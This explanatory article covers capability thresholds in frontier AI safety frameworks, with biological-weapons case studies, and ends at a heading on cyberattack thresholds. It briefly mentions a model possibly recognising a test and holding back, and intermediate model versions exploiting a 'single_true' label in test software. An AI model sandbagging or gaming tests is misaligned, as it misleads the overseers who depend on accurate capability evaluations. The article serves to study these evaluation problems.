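# Capability thresholds as triggers in AI safety frameworks when progress is gradual

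## What a capability threshold is, and why gradual progress makes it hard to apply

A capability threshold is a described level of ability in an AI model at which the model's developer has promised to act, by adding safeguards, reporting to someone or stopping work. Many of the largest developers now publish these promises in documents generally called frontier AI safety frameworks ("frontier" meaning the most capable models of the day). The frameworks cover a few dangers, mainly help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself.

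Each promise is an if-then commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical one: if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will introduce stronger security, controls on the model's release and real-time monitoring. Developers don't have to agree on when such a model will arrive. One that expects it next year and one that doubts it will ever come can make the same commitment, and neither has to introduce the safeguards until they are needed. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, has described its own policy as an attempt to address risks that did not exist at the time of writing but could emerge rapidly.

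All of this depends on people being able to recognise when the "if" has come true. But models mostly improve by degrees, and Anthropic reported in the same account that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not say whether they had passed it.

### Origins and spread

The idea dates from 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it originated the idea. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023, as the research centre GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI followed in December 2023. The first version listed in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* is dated 17 May 2024.

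Four days after that, sixteen companies signed the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the UK Government's summary, they agreed to publish frameworks stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the most extreme circumstances. Four more companies joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories still had not published a framework by November 2025.

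In December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds. California has since made part of this voluntary practice mandatory. Its Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the National Law Review, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but lets them choose where to set those thresholds.

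### From threat model to safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a threat model, a specific account of who could cause which harm and how the AI would help. For biology, the threat model is someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological weapon but lacks the skill. OpenAI tracks a capability only if there is a plausible path from it to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The capability must also be measurable by tests. The outcome must have been out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria.

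OpenAI derives a threshold, stated in words, from the threat model. A model reaches the High level in biology when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could do using the tools of 2021. This difference is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with the model than without it.

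Letting novices try to build a biological weapon with a model's help would be too dangerous, so OpenAI measures the model's capability indirectly. Its indicator tests are automated evaluations that cover five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and include tasks such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a warning that the model may have reached the capability threshold. If the committee in charge wants more evidence, it can request a "deep dive", which may involve experts probing the model by hand or a study in a working laboratory.

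A model's test scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its full ability. OpenAI uses the most capable settings, a variant of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolding (software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps). The company still regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since someone may later find a better prompt or tool.

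The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, has not crossed it, or needs more evidence gathered. The group considers the results alongside "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the indicative threshold raises the question of whether the model has crossed but does not settle it. The group then sends its recommendations to the company's leadership, which can reject them.

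Safeguards come last. They include measures against misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its users, and security against theft of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI also commits to starting work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal determination that it has.

The other two developers with the longest record use the same chain under different names. The table compares OpenAI's levels with those in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

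| Developer | Level | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Tighter security; in biology and cybersecurity, also safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI | Critical | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked Capability Level, for significant harm | A risk assessment and proportionate safeguards |
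| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level (CCL), for severe harm | The same, plus a recommended security level and a written safety case that an internal body must accept before outside release |
| Anthropic | Four described thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Safeguards that Anthropic plans for itself (for weapons, at least the set called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3), with stronger measures recommended to the whole industry |

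Anthropic's row differs because the company dropped fixed levels for future models in February 2026. Its AI Safety Levels now refer to sets of safeguards already in use. Until October 2024, they also referred to classes of models.

The rows are not directly comparable. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to translate the three companies' wording into common terms. The companies' thresholds are similar for helping novices with known biological weapons. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect. The same model could therefore be High at OpenAI and below Google DeepMind's threshold, even if both companies apply their thresholds correctly.

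### Vagueness, measurement error and the proxy gap

Two careful people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. They may disagree about the meaning of a word in the threshold's definition, about a number such as a test score or cutoff, or about how that number relates to the model's effects in the real world. These disagreements need different solutions.

Vagueness comes from a threshold's wording. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons applies to models that "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. Doubling a novice's chance of success would surely count and raising it by a hundredth surely would not, but the phrase doesn't settle whether raising it by a fifth would, and no test result could. Some of the unclarity comes from omissions that better drafting would fix. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026),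 companies often don't specify whether the person using the model in an attack is a novice or an expert, which can determine whether the model meets the threshold.

The choice of baseline matters as much. OpenAI compares new models with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with the best AI models of 2023. These baselines are fixed, but many developers compare a new model with the AI already on the market. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that this can gradually normalise risks that nobody would have accepted at the outset. If each model is judged against the last and is only a little more dangerous, no model crosses the threshold, even though the total risk keeps growing.

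Measurement error, the difference between a test score and the model's true ability on what the test covers, is partly noise. Anterola and colleagues describe a series of trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models improved people's work on a biological protocol. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the warning line Anthropic had set at 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, appeared slightly less helpful. Anthropic's samples were small and it gave no confidence intervals, so the rise toward 2 and the later drop may both be due to chance.

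Another part of the error always understates a model's ability. Weak elicitation has this effect, and so does a model recognising a test and holding back, which Anterola and colleagues consider a possible explanation for the dip at Opus 4.6. Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer separates them. A saturated test can show that a model knows a great deal, but not whether the next model knows more.

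Even if every score were exact, there would still be the proxy gap, which is the difference between what developers test and the harm that the threshold is about. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. Existing tests mostly cover planning and parts of enhancement, where the obstacle is information. There is no agreed way to test what AI adds to formulation and delivery, where the obstacles are physical or a matter of practised skill. On one test of practical virology, the leading models score about 52%, against about 22% for human experts, yet trials closer to the whole process have shown only low and uncertain uplift. A model that outscores experts on such a test may or may not make an attack more likely.

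Fixing one of these problems tends to worsen another. METR observes that the developers xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. This removes the vagueness, since a score either exceeds the threshold or does not, but the threshold's value then depends entirely on how closely the benchmark is linked to the harm. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattack refers directly to the harm, as "additional expected harm at severe scale", but is close to untestable. Most developers still define their thresholds in words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts this with aviation and nuclear power, where explicit numerical risk limits are normal, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still lists missing quantitative thresholds among the weaknesses of the leading companies' frameworks.

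Anterola and colleagues tried to quantify expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage per successful attack. They give rough figures for cyberattacks, using records of real incidents as a starting point. They declined to give a figure for biological attacks because attacks of the relevant kind have hardly ever happened, so there is no record for correcting a bad guess about any of the three quantities.

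### Why smooth progress can look sudden

Suppose a task has 50 steps and every one must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole task in about 0.5% of attempts, because 0.9 to the 50th power is about 0.005. At 95% per step, it completes the task in about 8% of attempts, and at 99%, in about 60%. A gain of nine percentage points in per-step reliability therefore takes the model from almost never finishing the task to finishing it more often than not.

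The calculation has the same form as the one Anterola and colleagues use for attacks, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. Multiplying also magnifies measurement error. If testers estimate per-step reliability at 97%, give or take two points, the model's chance of completing the whole task is anywhere between 8% and 60%.

A single step that the model cannot improve limits the chance that a whole attack succeeds. If a laboratory procedure fails 95 times in 100 regardless of the model's advice, perfecting every other step cannot raise the overall chance of success above 5%. But some stages can be completed in more than one way. An attacker might synthesise a pathogen or take it from a clinical sample, and multiplying the stages' success rates while counting only one of these routes gives too low a figure.

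In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tasks. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a sum with a five-digit answer earns nothing unless all five digits are right. When they counted the wrong symbols in each answer instead, the jump in arithmetic across the GPT-3 family of models became a steady improvement. More than 92% of the reported jumps in one large collection of tasks occurred under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

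Later work supports part of this argument and qualifies the rest. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plots task performance against how well a model predicts text, rather than against its size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a particular level, then rose, even under gradual scoring. The choice of score therefore does not explain every jump. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) identifies a further obstacle in multiple-choice tests. Results on these tests depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one, which is much harder to forecast from scale. Test results can therefore be hard to predict even when the underlying progress is smooth.

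The "mirage" argument is less reassuring for thresholds than its name suggests, because many harms are all-or-nothing, even if all-or-nothing scores may be a poor way to study learning. An intrusion that fails at step 49 of 50 steals no data. For such harms, the sudden curve is the accurate one, and the smooth curve is useful mainly as a warning. A developer that tests only the complete task will see near-zero scores for several models in a row and then have very little notice before scores rise. One that tests the separate steps will see the rise coming but won't find a natural place on the curve to set the threshold.

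A developer also has to decide how often to test its models. Calendar time is a crude guide, because progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. Effective compute accounts for both by adjusting training computation for better algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computation and its methods have become three times as efficient, effective compute has grown ninefold. In October 2024, Anthropic scheduled full assessments for every fourfold increase in effective compute, or every six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training run. This is a sensible timetable for testing, but it doesn't measure how close a model is to a particular danger, because a fourfold increase might raise the model's success rate on each step of a task from 90% to 91%, or from 95% to 99%.

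### Where to set the trigger: an invented example

Imagine a test, with made-up numbers, on which a true ability of 60 marks the threshold. The test's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, so about two-thirds of scores fall within 5 points of the true ability. Safeguards work completely, but using them means a loss of 1 unit. Letting a model cross the threshold without them means a loss of 20 units. The developer knows nothing about the model except its score.

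Adding safeguards now carries a certain loss of 1. Waiting carries an expected loss of 20 times the chance that the model has already crossed the threshold, so safeguards are worth adding once that chance exceeds 5%. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance reaches 5% at 1.645 standard deviations below the threshold of 60, which is a score of about 52. At a score of 55, which looks safe, the chance is 16%, and waiting carries an expected loss of 3.2, compared with 1 for adding safeguards. At 50, the chance is about 2%, so waiting is better.

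The trigger should therefore be set 8 points below the line, even though a model that scores 52 probably hasn't crossed it. The size of the gap depends on how bad it would be to trigger too early or too late, and on how good the test is.

| Change to the example | Act when the chance of crossing exceeds | Trigger score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 52 |
| Unprotected crossing costs 100 | 1% | 48 |
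| Safeguards cost 5 | 25% | 57 |
| Safeguards cost 10 | 50% | 60 |
| Safeguards cost 15 | 75% | 63 |
| Test error doubles to 10 | 5% | 44 |

Much of the disagreement about thresholds is about which row of this table applies. Someone who thinks safeguards mostly annoy legitimate biologists and slow down useful products is using the lower-cost rows, and will want proof before acting. Someone worried about a pandemic is using the second row. The two could agree on every test result and still want triggers 15 points apart.

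The trigger of 52 also assumes that the developer has no other information about the model's ability. Suppose the developer believed before testing that the ability was about 45, with the same 5-point uncertainty as the test. The best estimate after the test is then halfway between 45 and the score, and the trigger rises to 63, above the line itself. This is correct if the prior belief is well founded, but if the belief is wishful, the developer has removed the whole margin without good reason. Weak elicitation can also leave the trigger too high. If it lowers test scores by 4 points on average, the trigger should be 48 instead of 52.

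A rule-out standard applies the logic of the example without the arithmetic. It requires safeguards unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold, so they apply when the developer is unsure. Anthropic adopted such a standard in October 2024, when it replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is "sufficiently far" from each threshold. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards under this standard in May 2025. OpenAI normally assesses whether a model has reached a level, but *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls on OpenAI's Astra model because the company "cannot rule out" that the model was Critical.

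When progress is gradual, a developer stops being able to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold long before it can prove that one has. In the example, the developer is no longer 95% confident that a model is below the threshold once it scores 52, but isn't 95% confident that a model is above it until it scores 68. Successive models can score between the two for years. Anthropic calls its own experience of this in biology a "zone of ambiguity", and has found that it causes a problem beyond the cost of the safeguards. A company can decide to protect its own models because they might have crossed the threshold, but, as Anthropic conceded, that possibility is a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

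## Biological weapons: safeguards switched on because the risk could not be ruled out

Anthropic and OpenAI first ran into this difficulty in biology. Within two months of each other in 2025, each company added its stronger safeguards to a new model while acknowledging that it didn't know whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### How the companies word the thresholds

Under Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025, a model crossed the lower threshold if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background".

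Anthropic and OpenAI don't put a number on "significantly" or "meaningful", and they also describe the person loosely. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so a physics graduate qualifies. OpenAI requires the background to be "relevant", and it's unclear whether physics is relevant to growing viruses. The person's background matters because advice that is enough for someone who has handled living cells may be useless to someone who hasn't.

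Small differences in wording can change whether a model meets a threshold. Anthropic's policy covered help to create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them. In a footnote to the report on its May 2025 decision, the company paraphrased this as "obtaining, producing, or deploying". A model that helps a novice produce an agent but not spread it meets the paraphrase but arguably not the policy. Anthropic has since revised the threshold, keeping the "and" but dropping radiological and nuclear weapons and limiting it to weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an AI Lab Watch post by a blogger who follows the companies' safety testing, says it is unclear which capability OpenAI's High level describes.

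The higher thresholds concern novel weapons. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can fully engineer a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. In 2025, Anthropic's equivalent was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons work of "moderately resourced state programs". Anthropic's lower threshold used the word "significantly", and it was unclear which of the two adverbs meant a larger effect.

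### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Under its rule-out standard, Anthropic had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" unless it could show the model was sufficiently far below that threshold.

A model that fails a rule-out test lacks some ability the threat requires, so the developer can be confident it is below the threshold. A model that passes a rule-in test has probably crossed it. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually need human participants. Most of the tests Anthropic ran on its new model, Claude Opus 4, were rule-out tests.

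The closest thing to a direct measurement of uplift was a planning exercise, separate from the protocol trials described earlier. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that one of 5 times or more would add significant risk.

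Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule the threshold out. The uncertainty in the control group's score, which Anthropic reported as 25% plus or minus 13 points, supports that caution. The 63% scored with Opus 4 is about 5.3 times the low end of that range (12%) and about 1.7 times the high end (38%), so the trial is compatible with an uplift above the danger line and with one well inside the acceptable range. On the other hand, every participant made at least one critical error, with or without Claude.

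The other results were mixed:

- On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling the threshold out and scores above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other.
- On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, far short of the 27 that Anthropic had set as the warning level and one fewer than the previous model.
- On a multiple-choice virology test it beat the experts' average, but so had the previous model, and Anthropic considered the test saturated.
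- Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the model over three days, saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, along with errors that would have stopped many attackers.

A smaller model that Anthropic tested alongside it, Claude Sonnet 4, scored between 50% and 80% on both virology tasks and showed an uplift of 1.70 in the planning exercise. Anthropic left it under the existing, weaker safeguards. A middle-range score did not trigger stronger safeguards by itself, and the company decided each case on the overall pattern of results.

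One test, a set of questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, had no agreed passing score. Anthropic took a score similar to the previous model's as weak evidence of safety, but warned in the same passage that this kind of reasoning can have "a general frog-boiling effect", in which gradual change hides that a threshold has been crossed.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, though it wrote in its announcement that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections". It wanted to have the safeguards working before it needed them and to find their faults early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives a further reason for acting early, which is that as models approach a threshold, it takes longer to determine which side they are on.

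The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that scan requests and answers and block those related to biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and applied more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. It expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests. It reserved the right to return to the weaker safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But the policy it adopted in July 2026 commits it to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections.

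### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI had already announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology. ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out multi-step tasks, was the first model it treated as High. In the system card, the report of test results published with a model, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

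OpenAI acted because progress was gradual. Earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of the High threshold. Each recent improvement might look minor, OpenAI wrote, but "collectively, we believe that steps like these can move the model across". Philosophers call this problem the sorites paradox: no single grain of sand turns a pile into a heap, but enough grains do. OpenAI chose a step at which to act, without claiming that this particular step crossed the threshold.

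The test results barely distinguished that step from others. On virology questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. On a test of faulty laboratory protocols, it had the best score so far, but below the median expert's 42%. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could significantly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience, but it also made mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

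Boaz Barak of OpenAI defended the decision in Fortune (2025), saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. OpenAI then used almost the same words when it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High.

### How OpenAI sets an indicative threshold

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a precautionary High rating in biology was routine. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind the rating in detail.

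OpenAI hypothesizes that a lack of laboratory skill holds novices back, particularly in troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (what experienced people know but rarely write down). It has experts answer questions about experiments that have gone wrong, and usually sets the cut-off at the 80th percentile, the score that places someone above 80% of those experts. On the virology test, 36 specialists averaged 22.1% and the one at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, so OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%. For the tacit-knowledge test, it instead uses the experts' consensus score, calculated from their most common answer to each question.

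OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse some questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal would normally count as a wrong answer. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on the score.

| Test for the High level | Questions | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
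| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded the cut-off on three of the four tests. On the tacit-knowledge test, the result depends on how OpenAI treats refusals and which expert baseline it uses. Astra's score corresponds to 38 correct answers out of 60, and the cut-off to 48. Counting the 16 refusals as correct raises the total to 54. The nonprofit SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, excludes refused questions, which would make the score 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the 80th percentile of experts on this test was 63%, so under its usual rule Astra would have narrowly exceeded the cut-off without any adjustment for refusals.

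Counting refusals as correct also makes adjusted scores a poor guide to progress from one model to the next, because a model trained to be more careful can appear more dangerous. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so its adjusted scores jumped. OpenAI attributes most of the jump to safety training rather than to new ability.

The cut-offs are based on small groups of people. Twelve experts took TroubleshootingBench, so its 80th percentile depends on the score of the third- or fourth-best of them. Astra's unadjusted scores on the two protocol tests were seven points apart, while the experts' cut-offs were almost eighteen points apart. Astra passed one test and failed the other mainly because the experts had found the first much harder.

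None of the cut-offs comes from an estimate of harm, so the proxy gap remains. OpenAI suspects that the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, and is considering retiring both. That would leave one test that Astra passed and one that it failed. OpenAI concluded that it should, as a precaution, treat Astra as High, but added that studies in real laboratories might change that conclusion.

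### Tests for novel weapons

For the Critical level, OpenAI uses four tests in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. One test is from its earlier set, and the other three are new and use unpublished data. Astra missed the cut-off on all four.

| Test for the Critical level | Scoring | Cut-off | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking variants of a viral shell (kept) | Rank correlation; 1 is a perfect ranking | 0.60 | 0.53 |
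| Effects of changes to a human protein (new) | Share of variation explained | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Virus entry into cells (new) | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (new) | Prediction error; lower is better | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI calls the cut-offs for the three new tests preliminary and says they were difficult to set. It chose them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and also used a statistical baseline for the bacterial virus test. The experiments are deliberately remote from weapons, which makes the tests safer to run but widens the gap between what they measure and the risk itself. The tests are most useful for ruling out dangerous capability. A model that can't predict how a well-studied human protein behaves is unlikely to design a new pathogen, but a model could pass that test and still be far from designing one.

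The two tests that OpenAI is retiring show how such scores can mislead. In one, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Some intermediate versions of the model worked out that there was only one from a label in the test software containing "single_true". The finished Astra scored zero, against 7.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other test used another AI model's predictions as the correct answers, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes.

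OpenAI applies a different burden of proof at each level. At High, it added safeguards without proof that a model was dangerous. At Critical, it decided that it need not treat Astra as Critical because the model fell short of four preliminary cut-offs. The difference makes sense because High requires safeguards that OpenAI already has, while Critical can mean halting development. The conclusion about Astra may also be right, since the model was well short on the three new tests. But Critical has the worst potential harm and the least settled cut-offs, and it is where OpenAI treats a model as below the threshold when there is doubt.

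### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Its 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and most were undergraduates. About half were studying biological sciences, a third other sciences or engineering, and the rest mainly humanities.

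The trial ran for eight weeks from late June 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. They then worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance.

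That outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

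The finer measurements favoured AI somewhat. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

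So these models probably gave these novices a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely. One of the models was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had placed under ASL-3 only the month before. The upper limit of 2.62 is slightly below the uplift of 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable, although Anthropic graded written plans, while Hong and colleagues counted successes in the lab. This is weak evidence that Anthropic introduced the safeguards before Opus 4 needed them, as it had intended.

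The study provides much weaker evidence about later models. Some failures came from the models, which often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials in the DNA assembly task. Better models could remove that obstacle without the novices becoming any more skilled. The participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and heavier users did no better than light ones. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

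The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require anyone to combine the tasks into a single process. The trial's most lasting use may be as a baseline, since repeating the same tasks with newer models would show how much more those models help.

### The zone of ambiguity

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. By then, Anthropic had moved on from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. Its 2025 policy called for new testing once six months of improvements had accumulated, so a trial like this takes longer than the time between the decisions it is supposed to inform.

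This is one half of what Anthropic means by the zone of ambiguity. The other half is that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly. When models failed those tests, Anthropic had good reason to think the risk was low. Now that they pass, the company can "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low". Passing isn't strong evidence that risks are high either, because the tests cover knowledge and an attack takes much more than that. Only slow studies with human participants could settle the question, and by the time the results arrive, the company has already replaced the models tested. Anthropic says it supported an extensive laboratory trial and the results were still ambiguous.

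More sensitive measurements would help. Hong and colleagues learned more from tracking 22 steps than from counting the nine people who completed the central tasks, and a trial that measured steps from the beginning could be shorter or smaller. Google DeepMind uses formal alerts below its threshold to deal with the same uncertainty, as a later section describes. The ambiguity was one of the reasons Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026.

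### Is precaution worth an uninformative threshold?

The argument for acting early is that safeguards cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. Anthropic found that it could run the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, while an attack with a biological weapon could kill thousands of people or more. Acting early also gives the developer time to find faults in its safeguards while mistakes still do little harm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers.

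The objection is that a threshold applied this way no longer conveys much about the model. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High, so the rating changed with little change in ability. OpenAI then kept the same rating as its models became more capable, describing both ChatGPT agent and, fourteen months later, Astra as High on a precautionary basis. Someone who knows only the rating can't tell whether OpenAI thinks a model might have just become dangerous or has probably been dangerous for a year.

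This objection is a good one against the label but a weak one against the safeguards, since waiting for a more informative moment would have left the models less protected in the meantime. The problem comes from using one announcement both to explain why the safeguards are on and to tell outsiders how dangerous the model is. A developer could separate the two by publishing its estimate of the chance that the model has crossed the threshold and updating it with each release. The estimate would be rough, but it could show that chance rising, say from 10% to 60%, while the label stayed the same.

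Precaution also becomes harder to justify as safeguards become more expensive. Anthropic has warned that the precaution it took at ASL-3 may be too expensive at higher levels, so the definition of the higher threshold matters more.

### Anthropic's new threshold for novel weapons

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team could then use the model to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

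According to the footnotes, "a small number" of specialists means, for example, hundreds. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading international programmes. The weapon must be able to cause consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

The 2025 threshold was about state programmes, while the new one also covers smaller groups. The new threshold also requires the model to provide more help. In 2025, "substantially accelerating existing processes" was enough, but now the model must replace a specialist, and one that only speeds up a specialist's work doesn't obviously do that. Experts can argue more usefully about whether a team would still need to hire someone than about what "substantially" means. But the new threshold is no easier to test, because nobody can safely have a team design and deploy such a weapon to find out whether it needed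 the specialist.

Anthropic itself judges whether its models have crossed the relevant thresholds. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report that discusses whether it believes they have, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy give final approval.

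## Cyberattack: OpenAI's Critical level and the Astra model

Tests can come much closer to the actual harm in cybersecurity than in biology, because a developer can repeatedly attack its own copy of a web browser but can't safely stage a biological attack. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. It presented this as a finding about what Astra could do, whereas its High ratings in biology had been precautions. Better tests didn't end the arguments, which were mostly about what the threshold's wording meant and what OpenAI had promised to do next.

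### What the Critical threshold covers

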